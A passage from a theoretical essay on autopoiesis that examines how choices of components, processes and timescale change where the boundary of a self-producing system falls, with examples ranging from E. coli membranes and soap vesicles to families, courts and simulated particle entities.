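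The value can also depend on the scale of description. One of their examples is the repeating string 0001 0001. Read one digit at a time, it has an *E* of about 0.81 and therefore a *C* of about 0.61. Read two digits at a time, it alternates between two of the four possible symbols, 00 and 01, so *E* is 0.5 and *C* is 1. If the environment had a complexity of 0.8 at both scales, *A* would rise from about 0.77 to 1.25 without any change in the system. Real data may be less sensitive to scale, since descriptions of the lake with between 8 and 64 symbols gave similar results, although using only two symbols hid most of the variation.

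Calculating *A* for every possible division and choosing the highest would not identify the glider's boundary. Suppose a glider crosses part of an otherwise empty grid, and the system is a region that contains its whole path. Every cell outside the region stays off, so the complexity of the environment is zero and *A* is infinite. *A* is also infinite for any larger region that leaves some empty grid outside it, so choosing the highest value does not select a tight boundary over a loose one.

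## How the choice of components changes the boundary

In a cellular automaton, the squares of the grid limit what anyone can count as a part. Living cells, flasks of chemicals and families leave far more choice. To see how much the boundary depends on this choice, suppose the rest of the frame stays fixed. One process supports another only if it makes something the other uses. The timescale is long enough for the system to replace its parts. The boundary goes around whatever the largest closed set of processes makes, as in the tidal pool.

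### The layers around a bacterium

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has two membranes. The inner membrane is a double layer of lipids with proteins embedded in it. A thin wall of sugar chains, joined by short strings of amino acids, surrounds it. The outer membrane surrounds the wall, and its outer face consists mostly of lipids with long sugar chains attached. Some strains also have a capsule, a loose coat of sugar polymers.

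The cell makes all of these layers. For example, it builds the units of the wall in its interior, passes them through the inner membrane and links them into the existing mesh. Production therefore doesn't single out one layer as the boundary, and it is more useful to ask which layers the rest of the network uses.

| Molecules counted as components | What the network uses the outermost layer for | Boundary |
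|---|---|---|
| Those of the interior and the inner membrane | Keeping small molecules in and making much of the cell's ATP, its energy carrier | Inner membrane |
| The same, plus the wall | Material: the cell breaks down roughly half of its old wall each generation and reuses the pieces | Wall |
| The same, plus the outer membrane | Pores through which sugars enter | Outer membrane |
| The same, plus the capsule | Nothing, in laboratory broth | Outer membrane |

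The boundary moves outwards as the list grows, but it stops at the outer membrane. Adding the capsule makes no difference because the cell makes it but no other process uses it, as with the gum in the tidal pool. The capsule can protect the cell inside an animal, but protection is a different relation. The shorter lists leave out molecules that the network both makes and uses, and somebody who knew the chemistry would have no reason to omit them. The choice of components therefore matters less here than it seems at first from the table.

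The two membranes are only about 30 nanometres apart, in a cell roughly 1,000 nanometres wide. They might count as one boundary for someone measuring how fast bacteria swim, but not for someone designing an antibiotic that has to get through both.

Whether the network needs the wall can depend on the cell's surroundings. Joshua Lederberg (1956), in *Bacterial Protoplasts Induced by Penicillin*, showed that penicillin, which stops *E. coli* from building its wall properly, turns the cells into fragile spheres that burst in plain water but survive in a sucrose solution. This change is in the cell and its surroundings, not in an observer's frame, so two observers with the same list of components would agree that the boundary had changed.

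Enterobactin is a harder case. When iron is scarce, *E. coli* makes this molecule and releases it into the water, where it binds iron, and the cell then takes the two back in together. The network both makes and uses enterobactin. If it is still a component while it is in the water, no surface that the cell makes encloses the whole system.

Maturana and Varela's definition requires the components to form a concrete unity in space, which seems to exclude the cloud of enterobactin outside the cell. But under that rule, an enterobactin molecule stops being a component when it crosses the outer membrane and becomes one again when it returns. We can apply the rule only if we have already decided that the outer membrane is the boundary.

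### Micelles and vesicles in the laboratory

A bacterium has thousands of kinds of molecule, so people can argue at length about which ones belong on the list of components. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his group made much simpler systems from fatty acid salts, which are soaps. Each molecule has a head that attracts water and an oily tail that repels it. Above a certain concentration in water, the molecules gather into micelles, tiny balls with the tails on the inside. In less alkaline water, they can instead form vesicles, hollow spheres in which a double layer of molecules surrounds a drop of water.

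*Autopoiesis and the Definition of the Living* (Luisi, 2005) presents several of these experiments, including the reverse micelles that Varela also described. In a version published in 1992, the group combined ethyl caprylate, an oil that does not dissolve in water, with sodium hydroxide at 100 °C, at concentrations of 1.5 and 3 moles per litre. Hydroxide splits the oil into ethanol and caprylate, which is a soap. The reaction is slow at first because the two substances meet only where the oil touches the water. Once enough caprylate has built up to form micelles, they take up oil and bring more of it into contact with the hydroxide. The reaction then speeds up and produces more micelles, until the two layers become one clear solution. The published graph covers 40 hours.

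The group also made vesicles from caprylic anhydride, another insoluble oil, at 40 °C. This reaction was much slower, and its graph covers 500 hours. As with the micelles, the first vesicles sped up the reaction that made more of them.

In both experiments the soap only accumulated. In a further experiment, one reaction made oleate, a soap with a longer tail, from an anhydride, while another broke oleate down by oxidizing its double bond. The system maintained itself when the two rates were equal, grew and multiplied when production was faster, and decayed when destruction was faster.

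| Experiment | Supplied from outside | Made at or within the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Micelles | Ethyl caprylate, hydroxide, water, heat | Caprylate, with ethanol as a by-product |
| Vesicles | Caprylic anhydride, alkaline water | Caprylate |
| Oleate with decay | An anhydride, an oxidizing agent, water | Oleate |

Luisi tests for autopoiesis by asking whether a system makes its own boundary, whether it replaces the components it uses up, and whether it does so through a network of reactions that it generates itself. He regards any system that meets all three criteria as living.

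If soap molecules are the only components, the oleate system does well on the first two questions, because it makes its one kind of component and replaces what it loses. But if the components include the chemicals that drive the reactions, the system fails, because nothing in the flask makes them. It would be generous to call these chemicals food, like the bacterium's glucose. A bacterium turns glucose into lipids through a long series of reactions, using enzymes that it made itself. Ethyl caprylate already contains the whole tail of the soap and only has to be split in a single reaction, which is hard to see as a self-generated network.

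The problem is easier to see when the system contains enzymes. Schmidli, Schurtenberger and Luisi (1991), in *Liposome-Mediated Enzymatic Synthesis of Phosphatidylcholine*, used vesicles made of the lipid lecithin that carried four enzymes for making it. The enzymes made lecithin, but nothing in the vesicles made the enzymes. Someone who lists only lipids as components can say the vesicle produces its own components, while someone who also lists the enzymes has to say it produces only some of them.

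With either list, the edge of the vesicle is the same double layer, but the two investigators disagree about whether it is an autopoietic boundary. The six-step key could allow the enzymes as "permanent" components, as it seems to allow the catalyst in the 1974 simulation. But enzymes wear out, and a vesicle that can't replace them eventually stops making lecithin.

### Osmotic growths and a family

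In *The Application of Autopoiesis in Systems Analysis* (1992), Milan Zeleny and K. D. Hufford applied the six-step key to a living cell, an osmotic growth and a family, and concluded that all three were autopoietic.

An osmotic growth forms when a lump of calcium chloride dissolves in a solution such as sodium phosphate. The calcium reacts with the phosphate and forms a solid skin around the lump. Water enters through the skin by osmosis until the skin bursts. Some of the calcium solution then escapes, meets fresh phosphate and forms new skin over the gap. The resulting growth can look much like a plant.

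If the components are the particles of the skin, the growth is a reasonable candidate. The particles stay together because of their chemical properties, and they come from a reaction at the skin itself. But the experimenter supplied the calcium chloride that drives the process, and the growth uses it up without making more. If the salt counts as a component, it fails the last step of the key, and it is a poor candidate for the exception for permanent components because it is steadily depleted.

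Gail Fleischaker, who had written on autopoiesis as a definition of life, replied in *Are Osmotic or Social Systems Autopoietic?* (1992) that neither the growth nor the family is autopoietic. An account she gave in 1990, which Luisi reproduces, helps explain her reasons. In a living system, she wrote, molecules determine how the system is organized, this organization generates reaction pathways, and the pathways produce the molecules. An autopoietic system thus produces the network of pathways that keeps its metabolism going, as well as a wall. An osmotic growth repairs its skin by repeating one reaction, which would happen wherever the two solutions met.

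Fleischaker also held that anything with autopoietic production is alive. On that view, Zeleny and Hufford would have to say a salt skin is alive. They could instead say autopoiesis is broader than life, but then the concept would no longer answer Maturana's students' question about what is peculiar to living systems.

The family raises a different problem, because its components could be people or members. A family does not produce people through the relationships that make it a family. Children come from the bodies of their parents, who need not belong to the same household, and a son-in-law is already an adult when he joins. But a family does, in a sense, produce members, as when a wedding makes a man a son-in-law. Luisi reuses the diagram of a self-producing cell to show the same process in social groups such as a city or a political party. A newcomer takes the place of the nutrient,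 and the group turns the newcomer into a member.

Luisi puts a question mark after "social autopoiesis" and quotes Varela's complaint that treating the limit of a human group as a membrane is an abuse of language. "Member" is a problematic component because, when a man marries into a family, he and other people start to treat him differently but his body stays the same. Whitaker (1995), in *Autopoiesis and Social Systems*, points out that roles are projections of observers, including the people who take part, so a system that maintains roles depends on observers.

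If a family's components are its members, its boundary depends on observers, but mostly on those inside the family. A visiting sociologist can still be wrong about who belongs to it, just as a foreigner can be wrong about where a national border lies.

### People or communications

Companies, churches and states can also outlive all their members. Mingers, in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, explains that people have suspected these organizations are autopoietic because, like cells, they keep their identity while their components come and go. But they do not make the people who replace departing members.

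The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by changing the components. For him, a social system consists of communications, each of which combines information, the act of communicating it, and its comprehension. Communications lead to further communications, and people belong to the system's environment. Luhmann did not think this made people unimportant, since a social system depends on its environment, as a bacterium does. In *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse*, Leydesdorff (2009) quotes him as separating life from meaning and then dividing systems of meaning into those that use consciousness and those that use communication. A conversation between two people would therefore involve two bodies, two minds and one social system, with no parts in common.

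According to Whitaker, Luhmann regarded a legal system as closed in its norms, because legal norms refer to one another, but open in its knowledge, because it must connect those norms to events outside the system. Suppose a woman abroad writes to a court to appeal against a fine. If the system's components are communications, her letter is inside the system and the judge who reads it is outside. If the components are the people who work at the court, the judge is inside, and the woman and her letter are outside.

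The bacterium's layers were nested, so adding to the list moved the boundary a short way outwards. The court's two boundaries are in different spaces and neither contains the other, so there is no distance between them. For the invariance test, one could still compare them on a record of every physical event involved in the appeal. They would not match, because the judge's digestion would belong to the court only under one list and the writing of the letter only under the other.

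Other lists are possible. Whitaker contrasts Luhmann with Maturana, who held that no society exists beyond the individuals in it, and with the German sociologist Peter Hejl. Hejl counted people as components only insofar as they interact over a way of seeing things that they have come to share. He stressed that a person, unlike an enzyme, can belong to several social systems at once and can leave any of them. Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, applied the six-step key to firms and concluded that they can be autopoietic, with employees' "firm-specific communicative sub-domains" as the components rather than employees or messages. Zeleny, in *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, later preferred physical components that act, from parts of cells up to human beings. He regarded every organism as a society of such components, and therefore all autopoiesis as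 social.

Varela rejected all social versions of autopoiesis. He called social systems autonomous, meaning that their interactions have closure, but he thought it far-fetched to describe those interactions as producing components. Social systems also lack the spatial boundary that a cell forms by producing its components.

Whitaker reports a defence of Luhmann's choice of components by one of Luhmann's supporters, John Bednarz. If a social system is to be autopoietic, it must produce its own components. It doesn't produce people, so its components must be something else. A further objection to Luhmann's choice is that, on this reasoning, the components are chosen to make the system autopoietic. Almost anything could be made autopoietic in the same way, as long as one could find something it produces.

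Biologists also choose components that they know the system makes. They count molecules, which cells make. If they counted atoms, no bacterium would be autopoietic, because bacteria don't make atoms. It is reasonable to look for production at the level where it happens, and chemists can show, without mentioning autopoiesis, that one molecule in a cell helps to make another. Luhmann's theory needs similar independent evidence that communications make communications, which Bednarz's argument does not supply.

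### Whether the components have to be molecules

Maturana later argued, in *Autopoiesis, structural coupling and cognition* (2002), that autopoiesis occurs only among molecules, because molecules can interact to form an open-ended variety of other molecules and he thought nothing else could do this. Razeto-Barry's *Autopoiesis 40 years Later. A Review and a Reformulation* (2012) also tied the concept to molecules, as part of a more exact definition meant to fit living things and nothing else.

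Restricting components to molecules would reduce the disagreement. Families, firms and courts would qualify as autopoietic only if someone described them as collections of molecules and showed that they make their own molecules, which would be very hard. Gliders would not qualify, whether or not one counts their off cells.

Bich and Arnellos argue that the link to molecules was not a late addition, because in 1970 Maturana was already describing living systems in terms of energy-releasing metabolism and the replication of molecules. That is true, but the passage they quote concerns living systems "as they exist on earth today", so it does not establish what every autopoietic system has to consist of.

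A better argument comes from the definition of autopoiesis, which explains production as "transformation and destruction". The product of one process must serve another, either as material or as something that acts on material, and it must break down, so that the system has to keep replacing it. Molecules in a cell meet these conditions, but the bricks of a house don't, because no brick helps to make another. The members of a family, considered as people, don't meet them either, because the family's relationships don't turn one person into material for the next.

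Maturana and Varela also wrote that most properties of the components "are irrelevant and can be any". Bich and Arnellos explain that the remark covers only properties that play no part in the system's interactions and transformations, so it does not mean that components can be anything at all. An enzyme's colour is irrelevant in this sense, unlike its ability to cut a sugar.

The definition limits which components qualify, but only by what they can do. Bich and Arnellos require only that components have properties like those of molecules. If something else could be transformed, act on other components and decay in the same way, it would qualify under their argument. Maturana would need to show that only molecules can do this, and showing that bricks and relatives cannot is not enough.

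Communications are a more serious candidate. They disappear as soon as they happen, so a social system has to keep producing new ones, and in this respect they are more like molecules than people are. Bich and Arnellos distinguish two kinds of closure. A system has operational closure if the results of its operations stay within it, and organizational closure if the production of each component can also be traced within it. When one judge's ruling leads to a ruling by another, the result stays within the law. But tracing how the new ruling was produced means going through the second judge's brain, which Luhmann put in the environment.

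Luhmann could reply that a cell also needs things from outside, such as glucose. The supply of food does affect which of a bacterium's genes are active, but the bacterium's own DNA and enzymes mostly determine which protein it makes next. The judge, by contrast, reads the earlier ruling, decides what it implies and writes the new one. Lawyers might answer that the law leaves the judge very little to decide in easy cases. That would make some rulings more like products of the law, but somebody would still have to write them. The judge's role in producing rulings seems a better reason to doubt that courts are autopoietic than the fact that rulings are not molecules.

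Razeto-Barry's later work with Mario Villalobos also suggests that the strict rule goes beyond the original theory. The two concede that the extended view they oppose has some basis in the original formulation, and they find that formulation excessively disembodied. If the original definition had already confined autopoiesis to molecular bodies, they would not have needed to offer a more embodied version.

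The rule that only molecules count as components is therefore partly a choice of frame. A definition of life as biologists know it can reasonably require molecules, since every known organism consists of them. But "all living things are molecular" then becomes true by definition, so nobody could discover an exception. Someone who wants to know which systems make themselves has less reason to accept the rule, and can instead ask whether the proposed components produce one another.

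Those who accept the rule that components must be molecules still have to decide which molecules count. The rule excludes Luhmann's communications, but it does not settle whether the enzymes in Luisi's vesicles are parts of the system or equipment it uses, or whether enterobactin is still part of the bacterium while collecting iron in the surrounding water.

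## How the choice of processes changes the boundary

When enterobactin picks up iron outside the cell, that event could count as something the bacterium does or as something that happens in the water. The answer may depend on what one process must do for another to count as supporting it. To vary only this criterion, suppose that the components are always molecules and that the timescale is long enough for a cell to replace its proteins.

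### Producing and enabling

Production is the relation from the earlier examples, in which one process makes something that another uses, either as material or as a tool.

In *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, Emmy Brown and Sean Vittadello say that one process enables another, within a given system, if it provides some of the conditions the other needs. The second process would not be happening if the first had not happened. For example, trees enable birds to nest in them, although they don't make the nests. Enabling is direct if the two processes also overlap in space for some period and physically interact there.

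A process that produces something another process uses often enables that other process, but not always. For example, a cell with two sources of sugar may use sugar from both and still be able to manage if it loses either one.

### A bacterium that digests starch outside itself

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* secretes amylase, an enzyme that cuts starch into sugars. Starch molecules are too large to enter the cell, so amylase cuts them outside, and transporter proteins bring the sugars in. Suppose a single bacterium lies against a piece of rotting potato and starch is its only source of carbon.

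Seven processes are enough for a sketch. The potato supplies starch. Inside the cell, protein synthesis builds all the proteins, including amylase. Metabolism turns sugar into building materials and ATP, and membrane building turns some of those materials into membrane. Secretion moves amylase out of the cell, digestion cuts the starch into sugar, and import moves the sugar in. An arrow below means the process on its left makes something that the processes on its right use.

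```
starch supply      →  digestion
protein synthesis  →  metabolism, membrane building,
                      secretion, digestion, import
metabolism         →  protein synthesis, membrane building,
                      secretion, import
membrane building  →  metabolism, secretion, import
digestion          →  import, metabolism
```

The largest closed set is what remains after repeatedly deleting every process that receives no arrow from the others or sends none to them. This removes starch supply, because nothing in the list supports it, and secretion and import, because they move molecules without making any. Digestion is among the four processes that remain, because protein synthesis makes its enzyme and metabolism uses its sugar. If only production counts, the network boundary therefore includes digestion, which happens outside the cell, but excludes secretion and import, which connect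 digestion to the cell.

Now add three enabling arrows.

```
secretion          →  digestion
import             →  metabolism
membrane building  →  protein synthesis
```

The amylase could not reach the starch without secretion, and the sugar could not reach the cell's interior without import. The ribosomes and their materials would drift apart without a membrane. Secretion and import now have outgoing as well as incoming arrows, so the closed set has six members and digestion is inside it again.

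To exclude digestion, someone could apply Brown and Vittadello's idea of directness to production. Protein synthesis and digestion take place on opposite sides of the membrane and never touch, so the arrow between them disappears, and so does the arrow from digestion to metabolism.

| Arrows that count | Closed set | Outside digestion |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Protein synthesis, metabolism, membrane building, digestion | Inside |
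| Production and enabling | The same four, secretion, import | Inside |
| Direct production | Protein synthesis, metabolism, membrane building | Outside |
| Direct production and direct enabling | The same three, secretion, digestion, import | Inside |

The third rule gives the boundary most people would expect, but only because the list treats protein synthesis as one process that fills the whole interior. An enzyme has to drift from the ribosome that built it to the place where it works. Brown and Vittadello treat the diffusion of ribosomes through the cell as a separate process. If the list did the same for enzymes, direct production would fail inside the cell too, and little or nothing of the closed set would remain. To get the cell back, one has to let arrows skip movement or count movement as a process, and either choice also brings digestion back. One could allow this only for movement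 that stays inside the membrane, but doing so assumes the boundary that the rule was supposed to identify.

### One network, two bacteria

A second bacterium makes it even harder to identify organisms by looking for closure. Suppose the neighbour has lost its amylase gene and lives on sugar that the first cell's enzyme releases. The neighbour's metabolism and protein synthesis support each other, and digestion supplies them both. The largest closed set now includes both cells, even though the neighbour does nothing to support the first cell.

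Brown and Vittadello prove that each process in a closed graph lies either on a cycle or on a path from one cycle to another. A one-way supply between two self-sustaining loops is therefore enough to join them.

Choosing the smallest closed set doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Vittadello also prove that a closed graph with no smaller closed graph inside it is always a single cycle, and one bacterium contains a great many such cycles. Protein synthesis and metabolism, for example, together form one. Closure shows which processes depend on one another, but separating one bacterium from the next requires something else.

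### What the membrane does on the extended view

Virgo and others who defend extended autopoiesis identify the organism with its network of processes. They say that the membrane marks the organism off as a unit in space but doesn't determine which processes belong to it. Virgo notes that Maturana and Varela give no examples of a process. His own examples range from a step in the Krebs cycle, part of the cell's energy metabolism, to learning to walk. This list already goes beyond production, since learning to walk doesn't make a component in the way a reaction does.

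He also appeals to Maturana and Varela's rule that a feedback loop through the environment belongs to a larger machine. And he argues that "inside" and "outside" are ill-defined at the scale of molecules, because molecules keep crossing the membrane and the membrane can break and re-form. This last argument is weaker. A lipid halfway through the membrane may be neither inside nor outside, but an amylase molecule on a grain of starch is plainly outside. A better argument is that being inside the membrane is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to the system. For example, a virus copying itself inside a bacterium does nothing for the bacterium's production.

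In a simulation that Virgo describes, the choice of relation does decide what belongs to the system. It begins with a food, U, and a chemical, V, that makes more of itself from U:

U + 2V → 3V

The simulation adds U everywhere, V decays, and both diffuse. At suitable rates V gathers into spots that last, though they have no wall and simply thin out at the edge. Virgo then adds a third chemical, W, that feeds on V in the same way:

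V + 2W → 3W

W can form a tail behind a spot, and the spot keeps moving away from the tail. The tail's direct effect on the spot is purely harmful, but the movement it causes lets the spot survive in some environments where a spot without a tail would die.

If only production counts, V feeds W and gets nothing back, so W looks like a parasite. If enabling also counts, then wherever a spot needs a tail to survive, the growth of V, the growth of W and the movement of the whole form a closed loop, and the tail is part of the system. Whether a spot needs a tail is a fact about the simulation, independent of the observer.

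Virgo (2019) concludes that the body is a biological solution to a problem about individuality. The body keeps an organism distinct from its surroundings and from other organisms, and preserves what is distinctive about it. This seems right about the two bacteria, which share a reaction but have separate ribosomes and DNA because each has its own membrane. It is also a large concession, because a theory that identifies organisms with networks then needs bodies to tell the networks apart.

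The enactivist Di Paolo (2008) argues in *Extended Life* that an organism and a cogniser need not occupy the same region, and that cognition has no location because it is a relation. So someone could say that a bacterium's interactions with starch extend into the water and still hold that the bacterium ends at its membrane.

### The living being as a body

Villalobos and Razeto-Barry object to identifying the organism with the network. They hold that a living being is an autopoietic body, embedded in its environment but not partly made of it. They accept that living beings normally belong to broader autopoietic systems that include the environment.

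In *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, a reply to commentators, Villalobos (2019) defines a body as a system whose own structure helps to stop its components from spreading out, at least under the conditions that somebody is observing. A body doesn't need a sharp edge, since the sun is a body and nobody can say exactly where it ends. A bacterium stays together because of its membrane and the consistency of its cytoplasm. In an autopoietic body, the production network and the body also have to make each other possible. This requirement excludes reactions in a test tube, as does Maturana and Varela's rule about containers. It also excludes the cycles of the biosphere, since the Earth's gravity keeps them together and existed before life did.

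Villalobos restricts "poiesis" to chemical reactions that build, alter or destroy molecules, which excludes osmosis and protein transport even though they may be vital to a cell. Peeters, a commentator, imagined a brain kept alive in a vat and controlling a distant body by radio, and thought that the two would form one living being. Villalobos counts two, because the vat maintains the brain chemically while the radio link only coordinates it with the distant body. The physical facts are the same in both cases, but counting by chemical maintenance gives two organisms and counting by coordination gives one.

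But Villalobos and Virgo agree more than one might expect about the bacterium on the potato. Villalobos accepts that digestion outside an organism can extend its autopoietic network, and denies only that it extends the autopoietic body. He also calls secretion allopoietic, because its products do not remain part of the living being. That classification fits amylase poorly, because although the enzyme leaves the cell for good, the cell recovers the sugar that the enzyme releases and uses it to make more enzyme.

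He tests whether something is part of the body using the example of an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles attached to its abdomen. Without the bubbles the insect would suffocate, but its cells would not disperse, so the bubbles are not part of its autopoietic body. By the same test, amylase is not part of the bacterium's body, since a starving bacterium doesn't fall apart at once. But it does fall apart eventually, when it can no longer repair its membrane, and a dead insect also decays. The test therefore gives the intended answer only if it is applied soon after the bubbles or the amylase are removed.

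Commentators disagreed about the embodied view. *Entrenchment implies that physiological and developmental processes are not organism-bound* supports it, and argues that such processes are centred on the organism even though it does not contain them. Starch digestion is a plausible example, at least until a neighbouring organism starts feeding on the sugar. *Two challenges to the embodied version of the autopoietic theory* (2020) argues that Villalobos and Razeto-Barry cannot explain the intuitive difference between living beings that seem to extend and those that are merely embedded. It also objects to how they draw a system's boundaries.

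One difficulty is that resistance to spreading out comes in degrees. Cells of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that hunts in swarms, move together as a mass but separate easily. It isn't clear how firmly they would have to stick together to become one body.

Villalobos replies that "living beings are autopoietic bodies" is not a definition. He compares it to the statement that water is H₂O, which is true and informative even though river water contains other things and chemists have no exact limit on impurities. The comparison is a fair defence of the general claim, but it helps less with the swarm, where the question is how many living beings there are.

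He also reports that some commentators, including Randall Beer, doubted that the debate was scientifically useful because they saw it as largely verbal. This criticism is reasonable for the single bacterium on the potato, since the two sides could agree on every reaction and still disagree about what to call "the bacterium". The dispute has more substance when there are two bacteria. Someone who follows only the network can count them as one system, even though a microscope shows two, and this would matter when trying to explain why one of them died.

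### Individuals held together by bonds

The living beings that Villalobos describes need a body but not necessarily a membrane. In *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*, Nemanja Kliska and Chrystopher Nehaniv simulate entities that have neither a membrane nor an interior. Their particles drift in a sealed three-dimensional box and bond into branching structures. Chain particles can bond to two others, and hub particles to four. A hub can turn two food particles into a chain particle, or use up two chain particles to become two hubs. Chain particles and hubs eventually decay back into food.

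Each simulation began with 1,000 food particles, one red hub and one blue hub. New particles take the colour of the hub that made them. Colour only shows where each particle came from and doesn't affect any reaction. Kliska and Nehaniv count any set of particles connected by bonds as one individual if it includes a hub.

They then blocked reactions one after another to see when the red and blue entities would stay separate.

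| Reactions allowed | Result | Share of all material in the entities |
|---|---|---|
| Broken chains can rejoin, and loose chain particles can attach to any entity | Red and blue merged into one structure of about 227 particles, which kept breaking and re-forming | 97% |
| Only loose chain particles can attach | About 65 small entities, each with hubs of one colour and chain particles of both | 81% |
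| Neither | About 54 even smaller entities, each of a single colour | 61% |

In the last case, every entity consists of particles that it made itself. Kliska and Nehaniv regard each entity as autopoietic and say it has a metabolic boundary, because its possible reactions determine what it can take in. Staying separate was inefficient, since entities wasted parts they could have taken from others. The figures come from one sample run for each set of rules, so the exact sizes might vary in other runs. The separation of colours is more certain because it follows from the rules.

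This is good evidence that self-producing individuals don't need a membrane, but it doesn't show that production alone can separate them. The box is sealed, so when a chain particle made by a red hub decays, a blue hub can consume the remains. The production arrows, if followed far enough, therefore join all the entities into one network. They are separate individuals because Kliska and Nehaniv also require each entity's particles to be bonded together, which separates the entities as membranes separate bacteria.

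Kliska and Nehaniv acknowledge that the observer plays a part in drawing the boundary. Chain particles carry no information about an entity's structure, so one could treat them as food. Then it wouldn't matter what made them, and the entities in the second experiment would be autopoietic too. They add that bonds were the natural test of membership here because no other force in their model holds particles together. Real organisms have several such forces, and more than one test might be reasonable. They mention fungi, whose threads branch through their food and digest it outside themselves.

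### Control instead of supply

Food and components differ in what they do as well as in where they come from. Leonardo Bich uses this kind of difference to limit how far a network extends. For him, the parts that matter are constraints, structures that steer a process without being changed by it in the short run. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out intact. Closure requires the constraints to depend on one another for their production and maintenance.

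On this account, exchanging materials doesn't move the boundary. A host and the bacteria in its cells may trade amino acids and still be two systems. Bich thinks the functional boundary expands only when organisms control one another's internal processes. In biofilms, which are layers of bacteria that grow on a surface, hungry cells can exchange enzymes as well as nutrients. Certain fungi and plants regulate each other's activity at a shared surface inside the plant's roots. One parasitic crustacean destroys a fish's tongue, attaches itself to the stump and functions as the tongue. In each case the organisms can form a larger closed system while remaining closed systems themselves.

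Bich's distinction sensibly keeps the neighbour without amylase separate from the first cell, because the neighbour takes only sugar from it, and sugar is a supply. It is less clear whether the first cell's own digestion is part of the system. The cell makes amylase, which controls a reaction, and this suggests that digestion is included. But the reaction gives back only sugar, which is a supply and not a constraint. Bich also counts spiders' webs among the constraints that organisms place in their environment, and contrasts these with functional integration. Amylase is rather like a web, since the bacterium makes it, releases it and lives on what it yields.

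Counting a process only if it makes something that controls another process would leave out most of metabolism, so it would not give a useful boundary for a bacterium. This rule would exclude starch digestion, but also most of the sugar breakdown inside the cell, which makes fuel and materials but no enzymes. The cell's ribosomes would still count because they build enzymes and the proteins of new ribosomes.

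*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces seven or more notions of closure to different research traditions and argues that the most coherent is a circle of efficient causes. An efficient cause brings about a change. When amylase breaks down starch, amylase is the efficient cause and starch is the material. Digestion qualifies if the cell only has to make the efficient causes of its own processes, because the cell makes amylase, but it fails if each process must also yield an efficient cause. Preferring efficient causes to materials therefore narrows the choice of relation but does not settle it.

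### Whether the world favours one relation

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, make the most direct claim to an objective answer, that closure itself determines the boundaries between interacting biological systems. Critics reply that investigators can redescribe the constraints, and that on closer analysis even a candle flame has closure. In *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model*, Rider responds to the charge that the theory is too inclusive by treating it as a model that aims at generality. The defence is reasonable, but people who build a model for generality shape it by what they want it to cover.

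Brown and Vittadello accept that closure is "partially perspective dependent". In one of their examples, a first reaction enables a second and the second enables a third, so there is no cycle. If an investigator treats the first and third as one process, a cycle appears. They welcome this, because comparing different descriptions can suggest what to study next. They also insist that each arrow is a claim about a dependency that experiments can test, so the arrows are not up to the investigator. For the bacterium on the potato, a biologist could delete the amylase gene and see whether the cell starves.

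Their mathematics could also be used to reject some cycles, though they don't propose it for that use. They define mappings from a detailed graph to a coarser one and check whether every cycle in the coarse graph comes from a cycle in the detailed one. The cycle made by merging the two reactions fails this test because the detailed graph has only a chain there. If someone instead merges the bacterium's secretion and import into "transport", then transport and digestion form a cycle that passes, because the detailed graph has a longer loop from import through metabolism and protein synthesis back to secretion. The test gives a reason to trust one cycle over another that doesn't depend on what anybody wants from the description, but it works only once somebody has chosen the relation that the arrows represent.

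Maturana and Varela define the network by one kind of process, production, which puts digestion inside the network for the bacterium on the potato. Enactivists who prefer enabling are often asking about autonomy, which is broader than autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the main developments in their approach as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it. Neither choice is a mistake about the bacterium. A biologist who wants to know what keeps its production going has to include the reaction on the potato, while one who wants to count the bacteria has to look for membranes.

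## How the choice of timescale changes the boundary

A liver cell makes its own enzymes, but it makes very few in any one second. An observer who watches for a second sees almost only old enzymes, which are part of the setting for reactions, while one who watches for two months sees the cell replace nearly all of them. The two observers can agree that the components are molecules and that only production counts, and still disagree about what the network produces.

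### Constraints and their timescales

Bich's constraints have to stay unchanged only in the short run, and Montévil and Mossio, whose account he draws on, say how short that is. Suppose a process turns A into B. C is a constraint on that process at timescale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. At τ, the process has a different outcome with C than without it.
2. The features of C that make the difference stay the same through the process at τ.

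An enzyme meets both conditions at the timescale of the reaction it speeds up. At a shorter timescale it fails the second condition, because it changes while bound to another molecule. At a much longer timescale it fails again, because it decays. Timescale here means the pace of a process, not its total duration. A bacterium may digest lactose for days, but the relevant timescale is the time it needs to digest a given amount.

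One constraint depends on another if the second, at its own timescale, steers a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosomes that build it. The dependence is direct for a given feature if no later step contributes to that feature. Messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, directly affects the number of enzyme molecules but only indirectly affects their shape, because other proteins help fold them afterwards.

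A set of constraints has closure if each constraint depends directly on another in the set and at least one other depends on it. The closure is strict if the set also cannot be split into two closed sets.

Each constraint in a closed set therefore has two timescales, one at which it works, *w*, and one at which something makes it, *m*. Montévil and Mossio state that *w* must be longer than *m* for at least one constraint and shorter for at least one other. A loop of three shows why. If C<sub>1</sub> depends on C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> on C<sub>3</sub> and C<sub>3</sub> on C<sub>1</sub>, then *m*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> = *w*<sub>3</sub> and *m*<sub>3</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>, so

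(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>) + (*w*<sub>3</sub> − *m*<sub>3</sub>) = 0.

None of the three differences can be zero, because nothing can stay the same and be under construction at the same timescale. Some must be positive and some negative. Most enzymes work much faster than the cell makes them. Alkaline phosphatase is an exception because it regulates the hardening of bone, which takes longer than making the enzyme.

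Nobody can find closure by looking at a single pace, so Montévil and Mossio recommend an interval long enough to include every relevant one. For an adult mammal, the paces range from a fraction of a second, for nerve signals, to a large part of the animal's life, for the upkeep of bone. Montévil and Mossio add that once an interval is long enough, closure will appear in any interval of that length during the organism's life. The timescale in a frame is best understood as the length of the interval chosen.

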